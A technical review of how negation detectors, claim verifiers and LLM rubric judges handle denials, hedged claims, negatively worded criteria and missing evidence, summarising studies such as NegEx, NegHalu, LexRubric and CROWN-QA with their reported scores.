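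Skeppstedt's Swedish version of NegEx had a recall of 81.9% on sentences with trigger phrases, almost the same as the English version, but its precision was lower, at 75.2%. She tested it on the section of health records where doctors weigh possible diagnoses, and a fifth of the sentences it wrongly marked as negated expressed doubt, with phrases such as "not certain". Some errors were specific to Swedish. The word for "without" can also mean "but", and the word for "non-" occurs in the names of diseases that patients do have, such as non-allergic asthma.

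Some of the variation comes from differences in how the programs were tested. In the later Pittsburgh study of 42,160 reports, physicians checked a sample of NegEx's labels and found 97% of them correct, compared with 84.5% for discharge summaries. But those physicians were told to count conditions from the patient's past as absent. NegEx labels a stroke as negated when it follows "no history of previous". That label counted as an error in the discharge summary study, but it would be correct under the Pittsburgh rule, even for a patient who had once had a stroke.

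Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ran unmodified NegEx and a machine-learning classifier on four collections. The classifier learns from labelled examples, using the surrounding words, negation cues and grammar. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Method | SHARP (radiology and breast cancer notes) | i2b2/VA (mostly discharge summaries) | MiPACQ (clinical notes, medical articles, doctors' questions) | NegEx test set (six types of report) |
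|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unmodified | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Classifier trained on the other three collections | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Classifier trained on the same collection | 93.5 | 93.6 | 73.6 | no separate training data |

NegEx did very well on its own test set and much worse elsewhere. Training on the same collection used for testing raised the score by about ten points or more on SHARP and i2b2/VA, but made little difference on MiPACQ, which has the most varied sources. The SHARP figures are imprecise because its test portion contains only 48 negated terms.

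Adding training data from other collections did not reliably help. A classifier trained on i2b2/VA alone scored 95.4% on the NegEx test set, while one trained on i2b2/VA and two other collections scored 69.9%. Differences in the length of the annotated phrases, the types of medical term and the amount of data did not fully explain these results. Wu and colleagues concluded that the most reliable way to improve negation detection is to label examples from the documents the program will process.

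The shift can be even larger outside medicine. Vincze and colleagues found that "or" signalled doubt in 98% of its uses in radiology reports, as in "viral or reactive airways disease", but in only 9% of its uses in scientific abstracts. A rule that marks every "or" as uncertain would therefore work well on radiology reports but usually be wrong on abstracts.

### Trained transformers and large language models

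Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learn from context instead of following a list of phrases. *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* (Su, Babore and Kahn, 2024) compared a transformer, CAN-BERT, with a rule-based toolkit, medspaCy, on 984 reports from a large American health system. CAN-BERT is small by current standards and had learned negation from other hospitals' notes. On 2,800 terms, of which about 390 were negated, the two had nearly the same recall, 78.5% for CAN-BERT and 79.5% for medspaCy. CAN-BERT's precision was much higher, at 76.8%. MedspaCy's was 35.6%, which means that almost two thirds of the terms it labelled as negated were not negated.

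The study's definition of negation may have contributed to that gap. It counted a term as negated only if the report explicitly said that the finding was absent, so it did not count "No clear pneumothorax" or "Rule out gallstones" as negated. A program that labels such phrases as negated would lose precision under this definition, although another project might accept those labels.

Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection in Radiology*, tested current large language models against smaller transformers on 6,000 reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. They scored each system on 12 words that trigger the hospital's alerts, such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax". The best versions of three small transformers, trained on 4,200 human-labelled reports, reached F1 scores between 98.2% and 98.5%.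 With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 97.4%, Gemma 4 95.7% and Qwen3.6-Plus 95.0%. When trained on at most 840 reports, the small transformers had no significant advantage over any of the three large models.

A hospital without thousands of labelled reports can therefore get good results by prompting a large model, but this is slower and more expensive to run. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost about $22 to process 1,200 reports, while one of the small transformers took 57 seconds and cost about one cent.

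Weng and colleagues also trained the small transformers on labels from the large models. This lowered F1 by about two points on average in the larger training runs. In one case, the drop was largest for unusual notation. With human labels, BERT detected 96.8% of the denials written in symbols or note form, such as "(–) Metastasis". With labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, it detected 66.1%, although GPT-5.3 Chat itself detected 97.2%. A small detector trained on a large model's output is therefore worth testing separately on such forms.

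The high scores apply to a narrower task than general negation detection. The training and test reports came from the same hospital, the scores cover 12 words, and the study included no rule-based program. The labels were also designed for deciding whether a word should raise an alert, so Weng and colleagues put explicit denials in the same category as diagnoses that nobody could assess because the patient moved or the image was poor. Neither should raise an alert, but a grader has to separate them, since "no infarct" is a claim about the patient and "infarct could not be assessed" leaves open whether the patient has one.

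### What a grader can use

These methods are most directly useful for checking the claim extractor. A grader can label the assertion status of each finding in both the original sentence and the extracted claim, then flag any claim whose status has changed. If the sentence reads "possible pneumonia" and the claim reads "the patient has pneumonia", the status has changed from possible to present, and the grader can correct the claim before it reaches the verifier. Labelling the evidence the same way would let the verifier match a "possible" finding in the text with a "possible" finding in the patient's record.

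A medical grader needs separate labels for findings that are present, absent, possible, hypothetical, about someone other than the patient, impossible to assess, or not mentioned. Merging any of the last four with "absent" records a denial that the report didn't make. Many conversions of the CheXpert labels do this with blanks, which mean the finding wasn't mentioned.

Comparing status alone will miss some errors, because the label applies to a term and not to the whole denial. NegEx would label "effusion" as negated in both "no large effusion" and "no effusion", because "no" is close to it in each, so the extractor's mistake of dropping "large" would pass the check. The Pittsburgh phrase list even included "no new" and "no significant" as denials, although "no new infiltrate" does not rule out an old one. To catch the missing "large", the grader also has to compare the words within the scope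 of "no", as BioScope's annotators marked it.

Detectors' performance varies so much between documents that a published score is a poor guide to how a detector will do inside a particular grader. The grader's developers need a labelled sample of the texts they intend to grade, with enough denials in it. Su and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 382 negated terms to compare their two systems, and labelled 2,800 terms to get them.

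Even a perfectly accurate clinical labeller cannot replace a verifier, because it labels what a text says without checking whether that is true. NegEx marks the pneumothorax in "no pneumothorax" as negated whether or not the X-ray shows one, so a fabricated denial gets the same label as a correct one. The label also doesn't record how thoroughly anyone searched before claiming that a finding was absent.

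## How language model verifiers judge negated claims and negatively worded criteria

The claim "the patient has no pleural effusion" is false if the patient's record describes a small effusion and true if the record rules one out. The record provides the answer in both cases, so a verifier that gets it wrong has misread the wording. If the record never mentions effusions, the problem is instead what a verifier may infer from the omission.

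Negation can also occur in a grader's instructions. Some graders use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of bleeding". A language model, usually called a judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If the criterion is "does not recommend antibiotics", the judge has to understand the answer and also apply the "not" correctly.

Older language models often ignored negation. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that BERT completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" in much the same way.

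### Adding one "not" to a claim

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, built NegHalu, a set of 1,950 pairs of texts. One text in each pair comes from an existing test of whether models can spot made-up statements ("hallucinations"). The other adds one "not" to it, which makes a true text false or a false text true. For example, adding "did not" corrects a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen, and adding "not" makes a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich false.

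Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write negated versions of 6,257 texts. They then ran GPT-4o three more times, with different amounts of randomness, to check whether each "not" had reversed the meaning and whether the new label was right. They kept only the 1,950 pairs that passed every check. Because the same model had written and checked the texts, they also read them all and corrected 29.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after the "not" was added. Each model was given two worked examples. About half of the texts in each version are true, so guessing would score about 50%.

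| Model | Answers to questions | Dialogue replies | Summaries | Biography sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 61.7 → 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 67.9 → 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 64.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 58.7 → 50.2 |

Llama-3-8B scored highest of the four models on the original texts but lost the most, falling from 76.5% to 55.3% on answers to questions and from 78.3% to 45% on dialogue. All four models also scored lower on two further sets of statements. The only score that rose was Llama-2-7B's on answers to questions, and it was no better than guessing either before or after the increase.

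Most of the models' errors on negated text came from rejecting true statements. Llama-3-8B labeled 36% of the original biography sentences and 89% of the negated ones as hallucinated, although half of each set was true. Across the answers, dialogue replies and summaries, Mistral-7B correctly rejected 578 of 600 false negated texts but accepted only 39 of 600 true ones. It would have scored almost as well by rejecting every negated text. A grader that used such a verifier would catch nearly all false negated claims but give almost no credit for true ones.

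Some of these rejections may be defensible under a strict standard. Every true negated text in NegHalu began as a false statement. Adding "not" to a wrong answer can make it true without answering the question, as in "The capital of Australia is not Sydney". And if the source neither supported nor contradicted the original statement, it may not support the negated version either. The accuracy figures don't separate these cases from ones where the verifier misread the negation.

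None of the remedies that Seo and colleagues tried closed the gap:

- **More examples.** With four worked examples, which mixed positive and negated texts, all four models still did worse on negated text in every test set.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Asking Mistral-7B to explain its reasoning, again with four examples, raised its accuracy on the original answers, dialogue and summaries from 52% to 70%. On the negated versions, accuracy rose only from 51% to 52%.
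- **Knowledge editing.** This technique changes a model's weights to store new facts while protecting what it already knows. Storing 1,000 negated facts in Llama-3-8B slightly improved its results on negated text, but its accuracy on the original biography sentences fell.

Adding "not" also made little difference to how the models' predictions developed from layer to layer, even though it reversed the correct answer. This fits the idea that the models treat "not" as one more word in the text, without applying it to the rest of the sentence.

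In a further test, about a tenth of the negations in three of the test sets were replaced with wording such as "fails to" or "impossible". Llama-3-8B's score on negated answers to questions fell by ten points, while its score on negated dialogue rose by more than six. Such large shifts from a small change suggest that the individual scores are not very stable.

### Newer models

All four models are much smaller than the leading ones, but some newer and larger models also have trouble with "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then on negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the negated question. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated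 version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The six open models in the study repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Experiments on the internal workings of four of them suggest that negation weakens recall of the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind ("Paris"), but that the weakening isn't enough when the model is very sure of "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues then trained models to shift their preference further when they were more confident of the original answer, which reduced the failures.

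A verifier only has to accept or reject a statement, which is easier than answering a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and people rarely ask such questions. Yes-or-no questions are closer to a verifier's work. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) put 14,320 of them to 29 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting where possible. A typical prompt states that Savir must be at the party, then asks whether it is correct that he will probably be there. Other versions ask whether this is "incorrect" or "not correct", and the right answer to both is "no".

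On average, the models were right 52.3% of the time with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Some of the strongest models lost the most:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |

Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a rhetorical question that invites agreement. The low scores fit this reading. A model that was guessing would be right about half the time, while one that consistently treated the question as rhetorical would usually give the opposite of the expected answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 84.5% of those with "not". People might well read the question the same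 way, so the low scores are partly the fault of its wording.

Developers can avoid this ambiguity by asking the verifier whether a claim is true. Across all the models, 71.0% of answers were correct when the question was "Is it true that...?", 58.4% when it was "Is it false that...?", and only 29.2% when it was "Does it not follow that...?" Many models also tended to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Only nine of the 29 were right more than half the time both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no", so a verifier needs testing on both kinds of question.

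### Checking denials in radiology reports

Results are much better on the task that a clinical verifier performs. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Given one statement and one report, Jev judged whether the report supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't address it.

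In one test, Huang and colleagues gave Jev sentences from chest X-ray reports into which other researchers had inserted errors. In 1,398 of them, the error changed a finding from present to absent. Jev gave 91.9% of these false denials less than a 50% probability of support. It gave a randomly chosen false denial a lower probability than a randomly chosen unaltered sentence about 98% of the time.

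They also wrote a stress set of 131 items covering nine forms of negation, uncertainty and clinical detail. Jev labelled 125 correctly (95.4%). The researchers then changed three expected labels that contradicted their own criteria and simplified one compound claim, which raised the count to 129 (98.5%). The first figure is more reliable because they made these changes after seeing Jev's errors. On the revised set, Jev labelled all 22 direct negations correctly.

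One of the two remaining errors involved a double negative. Jev labelled the claim "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicted, although it agreed with the report, which described a left effusion. The other error involved a claim about a broken femur (thigh bone). The chest X-ray report read "No acute osseous abnormality", meaning no new problem in the bones, and Jev again labelled the claim as contradicted. A chest X-ray doesn't show the thigh, so the report neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Verifiers, like claim extractors, have to work out what a broad "no" covers.

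A fuller version of the grader used Jev to check separately whether the claim and the report each denied the finding. If the answers clearly differed but Jev still rated "supported" as more likely, the grader moved half of the probability for "supported" to "contradicted". Removing this correction changed agreement between the grader's scores and radiologists' error counts by no more than 0.002, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A separate polarity check may add very little for a verifier that already handles simple denials well.

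GPT-5.6 Luna, which often repeated its answers in Yoon and colleagues' tests, also handled a simple denial correctly here. In all five runs with reasoning switched off, it labelled "No pleural effusion" as contradicted by a report of a left effusion. The demonstration used only three claims, but it suggests that a model's failures at answering negated questions don't directly predict how well it will verify negated claims.

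### Hedged claims and hedged answers

A verifier should reject "pneumonia" when the record says only "possible pneumonia", but accept the weaker claim when the record is certain. Jev labelled all 16 uncertainty items in the revised stress set correctly. Hasan and colleagues' questions test the same skill outside medicine. Some ask whether "probably" follows from "might", or "certain" from "probably", and the correct answer to both is no. When these questions and those on one other kind of invalid inference were asked without negation, Gemma 4 31B was right 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore accepted about a third of the conclusions that were too strong. A verifier with that weakness would give full credit to a text that states a suspicion as fact.

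A standard benchmark could easily miss such errors. In one collection that Huang and colleagues used, radiologists had counted errors of eight kinds in 100 generated reports, and two of the kinds concerned adding or omitting uncertainty. Excluding those two lowered the agreement between Jev's scores and the error counts only from 0.573 to 0.568. The overall figure is therefore a very poor measure of how well a grader handles hedges.

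A judge can also read a hedge correctly and still give the answer too little credit. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of open-ended answers about Chinese law, has a criterion that gives seven points for concluding that two men did not commit a particular trademark offence. The experts who wrote the criterion chose to give hedged answers no credit, explicitly excluding conditional conclusions of the form "if..., then...".

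Another seven-point criterion required the answer to say that the men might be suspected of other offences. The answer said that their conduct was more consistent with those offences, but the judge withheld the points because the answer did not directly say that the men might be suspected of them. The judge had instructions to reject wording that was too general or needed much interpretation. A human marker might have accepted the answer, since the criterion required only a statement of possibility.

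That is a single case, so it gives no error rate. Measuring such a penalty would require pairs of answers that differ only in their hedging, with evidence that justifies the hedge in some pairs and not in others. The LexRubric experts drew a similar distinction in their marking standards. Under those standards, a good answer includes a request for more information if that could remove the doubt, an acknowledgment that the law is unclear if it is, and a definite conclusion if the law is clear.

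### Negation in the criterion

A judge should change its verdict when the meaning of a criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health dataset with criteria written by clinicians. Gemma and Llama answered the users. Another model reversed the meaning of each criterion, and the researchers checked the rewritten criteria. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same answers against both versions of each criterion.

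The verdict changed as it should have for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. The judge found that 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's met neither version, and it rarely found that an answer met both.

Some of these verdicts may be correct, because a criterion can be reversed in two ways. "Advises the patient to take antibiotics" could become "does not advise the patient to take antibiotics", and every answer meets exactly one of those two criteria. It could also become "advises the patient against taking antibiotics", and an answer that doesn't mention antibiotics meets neither that criterion nor the original. If some criteria were reversed in the second way, the true error rate is lower than the figures suggest.

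The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same. In a second experiment, a model wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge accepted the good answer and rejected the bad one in only 37.7%, and did the reverse in 17.8%. Guessing would produce each result 25% of the time. A judge this weak would fail the reversal test even if it understood negation perfectly, so its failure on that test is stronger evidence about small judges than about negation.

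Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict many of the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. The word "not" appeared more often in criteria the judge found unmet than in those it found met. This could reflect a bias against negative wording, but the verdicts could also be correct, since a criterion that describes a fault should go unmet when the answer doesn't have that fault.

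Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, avoided the problem of how to reverse a criterion by keeping the meaning fixed and changing only the grammar. They took 12 criteria for conversations between a counsellor and a client and wrote each one in four ways, in Korean and in English:

- as a positive requirement, such as "the counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn";
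- as a negative with the same meaning, such as "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing";
- as a requirement with a condition ("if the client has not said that no summary is needed, ...");
- as a requirement followed by an exception ("this does not apply if...").

The condition and the exception are also equivalent to each other. If a judge gives different verdicts on equivalent criteria, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the test needs no human labels. Six low-cost models gave different verdicts on the positive and negative versions in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English, so at least 7% of the Korean verdicts and 6% of the English ones on these criteria were wrong. The true error rates could be higher, because the test misses cases in which a judge makes the same mistake on both versions. Verdicts on the condition and the exception differed at similar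 rates, 14.9% in Korean and 11.0% in English.

The models differed widely in how often they changed their verdict between equivalent versions of a criterion. On short conversations written for the test, with Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 3.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 24.3%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict between the positive and negative versions in 3.5% of cases in Korean and none in English. Opus was also allowed to reason before answering, so its low rates may not be due to its size. Claude had drafted the test materials, which may have helped the Claude models.

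In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then ruled that this violated the negative version of the criterion, so checking its account of the facts would not have revealed the mistake. Asking for a one-sentence explanation before the verdict made the models agree with one another more often in both languages, as did giving examples for the negative criteria.

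All the negative versions in this study were double negatives ("does not ... without ..."), which are harder to follow than a simple negative such as "does not recommend antibiotics". The results are therefore weak evidence of how judges handle simple negatives, but they support Han and Kim's advice to word requirements positively where possible.

### Criteria that take points away

Positive wording is less useful when a criterion describes a fault. LexRubric's 12,337 criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points, and those with negative values describe things that an answer should not do. If $p_j$ is the value of criterion $c_j$, the score of answer $y$ is

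$$S(y) = \sum_j p_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ matches } c_j].$$

Suppose a rubric deducts eight points from any answer that meets the criterion "gives misleading legal information". A judge that treats "met" as meaning "this answer is good" will mark a sound answer as meeting the criterion and a misleading one as not meeting it. The sound answer then loses the eight points instead of the misleading one, which changes the difference between their scores by 16 points. If the score is used as a training reward, this error favours the misleading answer.

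Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this in their instructions for LexRubric's judge. The judge is told to decide only whether the answer matches the description, not whether the answer is good. For a criterion that describes a fault, "true" means the fault is present and the answer loses points. In one of the two examples given, a correct answer should receive "false" for "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information". The instructions also state whether the criterion being judged is negative. If its text mentions what a good answer would contain, the judge is to treat that only as background.

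The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of individual criteria. This figure combines criteria that add points with criteria that subtract them, so it doesn't show whether the instructions prevented reversed verdicts. A direct test would compare the judge's accuracy on the negative criteria with and without those instructions.

Adding a second judge may not catch many of the remaining errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models on nine sets of human-labelled criteria of many kinds. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. If judges share their mistakes on negative criteria to the same degree, a majority vote will repeat most of them.

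## When missing evidence justifies the answer no

A verifier that reads every "not" correctly can still go wrong when the evidence doesn't mention what a claim is about. Whether the claim should then count as false (the closed-world reading) or unknown (the open-world reading) depends on the source. *When Absence Is Evidence* (August 2026) formalises a rule for choosing between the two readings and introduces a benchmark, CROWN-QA, that tests whether language models follow it.

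### The coverage rule

The rule applies when nothing in the evidence supports the queried fact. Let $S(q)$ be the scope of the question and $S(E)$ the scope that the evidence describes, such as a period, a group of people or a collection of documents. Then

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete for } S(E) \text{ and } S(q) \subseteq S(E), \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

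For example, suppose someone asks whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. Three sources list the same titles, and none of those titles contains the phrase.

| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Covers all tracks? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | No | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
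| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

A matching paper could have ranked 21st in the search, or it could have appeared outside the main track. Only the index of the whole conference rules out both possibilities. The titles are the same in all three cases, so a verifier given only the titles cannot get all three right. It also needs the list's source, which is lost when the retrieval step passes on only the text of the passages.

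The rule also works for a grader with three labels. Given the full index, the grader should label the claim "no MLConf 2024 paper has this phrase in its title" as supported and the claim that such a paper exists as contradicted. Given either of the other sources, it should label the evidence insufficient for both claims. The "no" depends on the source's stated coverage being accurate, so the grader would still be wrong if an official index had accidentally left out a paper with that phrase in its title.

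### Over-closure and under-closure

Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence does not cover the question, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when it does. A useful test has to measure both errors, because a model can avoid under-closure by always answering "no" and over-closure by always answering "unknown".

The first half of the benchmark, CROWN-Synth, has 2,500 pairs of generated items about student records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. The two items in a pair have the same question and listed facts, but only one has evidence that covers the question. In half of the pairs, the other item's evidence is partial or its coverage is unclear. In the rest, that evidence is complete but for the wrong scope.

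The items express coverage in four ways:

- an explicit statement, such as "this is the complete list";
- a paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind;
- the type of source, such as a "master index" (complete) or a "highlights digest" (partial);
- a trap, in which the text mentions a complete source without establishing that the facts shown cover everything in it.

CROWN-Real, the second half, has 533 sets of three excerpts from real conference proceedings and American drug labels. One question asks whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The phrase is missing from all three excerpts, but only the full section justifies answering "no". The other two excerpts are a single subsection and the label's "Highlights" page, which states that it leaves information out.

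### What the models did

The table shows how often three fairly small models made each error on CROWN-Synth. Each cell gives the over-closure rate, the under-closure rate and the share of pairs with both answers correct, in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and evidence, no rule | 37.2 / 21.6 / 42.8 | 40.8 / 11.8 / 47.6 | 76.0 / 0.9 / 23.2 |
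| Coverage rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 / 60.0 | 13.3 / 19.6 / 67.1 | 44.6 / 5.4 / 50.5 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 / 68.1 | 12.4 / 7.8 / 79.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 / 70.9 |
| Rule and "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 / 56.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 / 66.2 | 31.0 / 6.8 / 62.3 |
| Rule and a second look at the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 / 49.4 | 16.6 / 13.1 / 70.4 | 51.8 / 2.0 / 46.6 |
| Structured certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 / 66.1 | 13.3 / 11.0 / 75.8 | 55.6 / 1.9 / 42.6 |
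| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 / 71.9 | 17.6 / 6.6 / 75.9 | 40.3 / 1.6 / 58.3 |

Without the rule, all three models answered "no" too often. Stating the rule helped each of them, and adding step-by-step reasoning helped further. Other prompts mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. For example, telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure.

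The models did much better when the text stated its coverage than when they had to infer it from the type of source. With the rule and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 got both answers right in 100% of the partial-evidence pairs with explicit wording, 99.4% of those with a paraphrase and 15.1% of those that depended on the type of source. In that last group, it was right on 92.9% of the complete sources but 22.1% of the partial ones, usually treating a "highlights digest" as a full index. Gemma was right on 6.7% of these partial sources and Qwen on 16.0%. The program that generated the items also assigned the correct labels, with manual checks on a sample, so a few labels may be debatable, but the failure occurred with all four types of partial source.

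The same weakness appeared with real proceedings. Haiku, again with the rule and reasoning, was right on all the excerpts that covered the question and on 98.1% of those that were complete for a narrower scope, but on only 27.8% of the partial lists. Gemma was right on 3.4% of the partial lists and Qwen on 66.5%. On the "Highlights" pages of drug labels, which state that they are incomplete, the three models scored between 85% and 100%.

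The structured certificate was meant to show where the reasoning fails. The model had to state the question's scope, describe what the evidence covers and then decide whether the evidence covers the whole question. When the final decision was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence. This was the case in 50.1% of Qwen's 858 errors, 45.4% of Haiku's 606 and 72.0% of Gemma's 1,438. The models misstated the question's scope in about a quarter of their errors. A script compared these free-text descriptions with the correct ones, so it may have counted some unusual wording as a mistake.

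These results suggest giving the verifier an explicit statement of coverage with each piece of evidence, so that it doesn't have to infer coverage from a source's name. The statement has to describe the evidence actually shown. In the trap items, a mention of another, complete source often misled the models. Asking for reasoning before the certificate made this worse for two of them, lowering accuracy on the partial trap items by 29.8 percentage points for Qwen and 37.2 for Haiku. The study did not test the largest models, which may infer coverage better.

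### How existing systems handle an empty result

A grader can avoid over-closure by never treating a lack of evidence as refutation. Saeed and Razniewski built this rule into the verification prompt for LLMpedia, their collection of model-written encyclopedia articles. The verifier may mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. In one of the prompt's examples, the claim is that the Bauhaus influenced a school's curriculum. The evidence doesn't mention the Bauhaus, so the correct verdict is "insufficient". As a safeguard, a program changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the verifier's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". The program changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

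LLMpedia's rule leads to under-closure when the evidence is an exhaustive list. Suppose a claim says that a certain physicist won the Nobel Prize, and the evidence is a full list of winners without that name. Under the coverage rule, the grader would refute the claim, while LLMpedia's rule requires "insufficient". The true claim that the physicist never won has the same problem. The prompt accepts claims that follow directly from the evidence, but it also requires "insufficient" for any claim about something the evidence doesn't mention. The grader may therefore never confirm a true absence claim unless a source states it outright. This limitation is acceptable for encyclopedia articles, since few of their sources are exhaustive, but it is a serious drawback for texts with many denials.

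Even with the rule, it is hard to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address. With Wikipedia as evidence, a human annotator agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 87.9% of the "supported" ones and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones. The last figure is approximate, because it implies that the annotator considered at least 27 of the 99 sampled claims refuted, but the paper's totals give 24.

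Another approach is to record what kind of absence a search has found. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, distinguish three findings in the logs of automated systems, all of which a reviewer might report as "no record":

- **Absence from what a search retrieved.** The record may exist even though this search did not return it, so the question can stay open.
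- **Absence from a complete view.** The reviewer has grounds to believe that the inspection included every available record that could match, and none does. This establishes that the record is missing now.
- **Absence from history.** No matching record ever arrived. Establishing this takes a reliable history of what arrived, or proof that the system kept everything.

A keyword search for "allergy" in a patient's record may miss a note that says "rash after penicillin". Reading the whole current record would catch that note, but if the hospital has deleted its older files, the remaining record can't show that no doctor ever recorded an allergy. Even a complete history couldn't show that the patient has no allergies, because some may have gone unnoticed.

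A verifier can check a complete record without having a language model read all of it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a method for checking claims about what an AI agent did, in which a program can search all recorded tool calls for a named tool and return a short result. If the search finds no matches, the recorded run contains no call to that tool. This doesn't show that the agent never looked up a price, for example, because it could have used a different tool. An exploratory search with no matches, or a shortened view of the log, doesn't establish that something is absent from the parts the verifier hasn't examined.

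A log can also be incomplete because the system never recorded some events. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, use the example of an agent that must cancel an order. If the log has no cancellation, either the agent did not cancel or the system did not record that channel. Before they count the missing entry as a violation, they require that:

- the log captures the relevant channels;
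- it captures how events depend on one another;
- the order of events is reliable;
- it is clear what each agent could see;
- the deadline is known;
- recording continued until the deadline.

If any of these is missing and nothing shows that the agent did cancel, the verdict is "undetermined". Annotators gave that verdict to 29 of 360 real logs.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a better verifier could make up for missing evidence. They took 398 pairs of runs in which one run met its obligation and the other did not, then removed one kind of evidence, such as whether an agent had received a message. In 328 pairs (82.4%), the two runs then looked identical, so no verifier could have judged both correctly. Restoring the evidence made 321 of those 328 pairs distinguishable again. The same logic applies to the MLConf lists without their source descriptions, although the experiment did not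 remove statements of coverage.

Software can also lose the distinction before any evidence reaches a verifier. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes written contracts for AI agents that give every lookup one of four statuses: resolved with a value, empty match, lookup error or stale. A lookup error never counts as a negative answer. An empty match means that the lookup worked and found nothing, and whether it counts as a negative answer depends on the source's coverage, which someone has to check in advance.

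Song's example is a program that has to allocate 600 kilowatts of electricity demand between two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the other has no capacity on record. A common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that follows the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site with the missing record. When the second site has a verified capacity of zero, both versions correctly report the shortage. This small test involves no language model and doesn't show how often the error occurs, but a grader could make the same mistake if its verifier receives an empty list both when a search times out and when it finds nothing.

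### What "not enough information" tests measure

Fact-checking datasets with a "not enough information" label don't necessarily test these distinctions. Dataset builders create items with this label by pairing a claim with evidence that doesn't settle it, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (May 2026) shows that their method determines what a verifier learns. The easiest methods use a fixed placeholder that means "no evidence", or a passage on an unrelated topic. Harder items use a passage that shares many words with the claim but leaves it open, or an inconclusive sentence from a paper cited for the claim.

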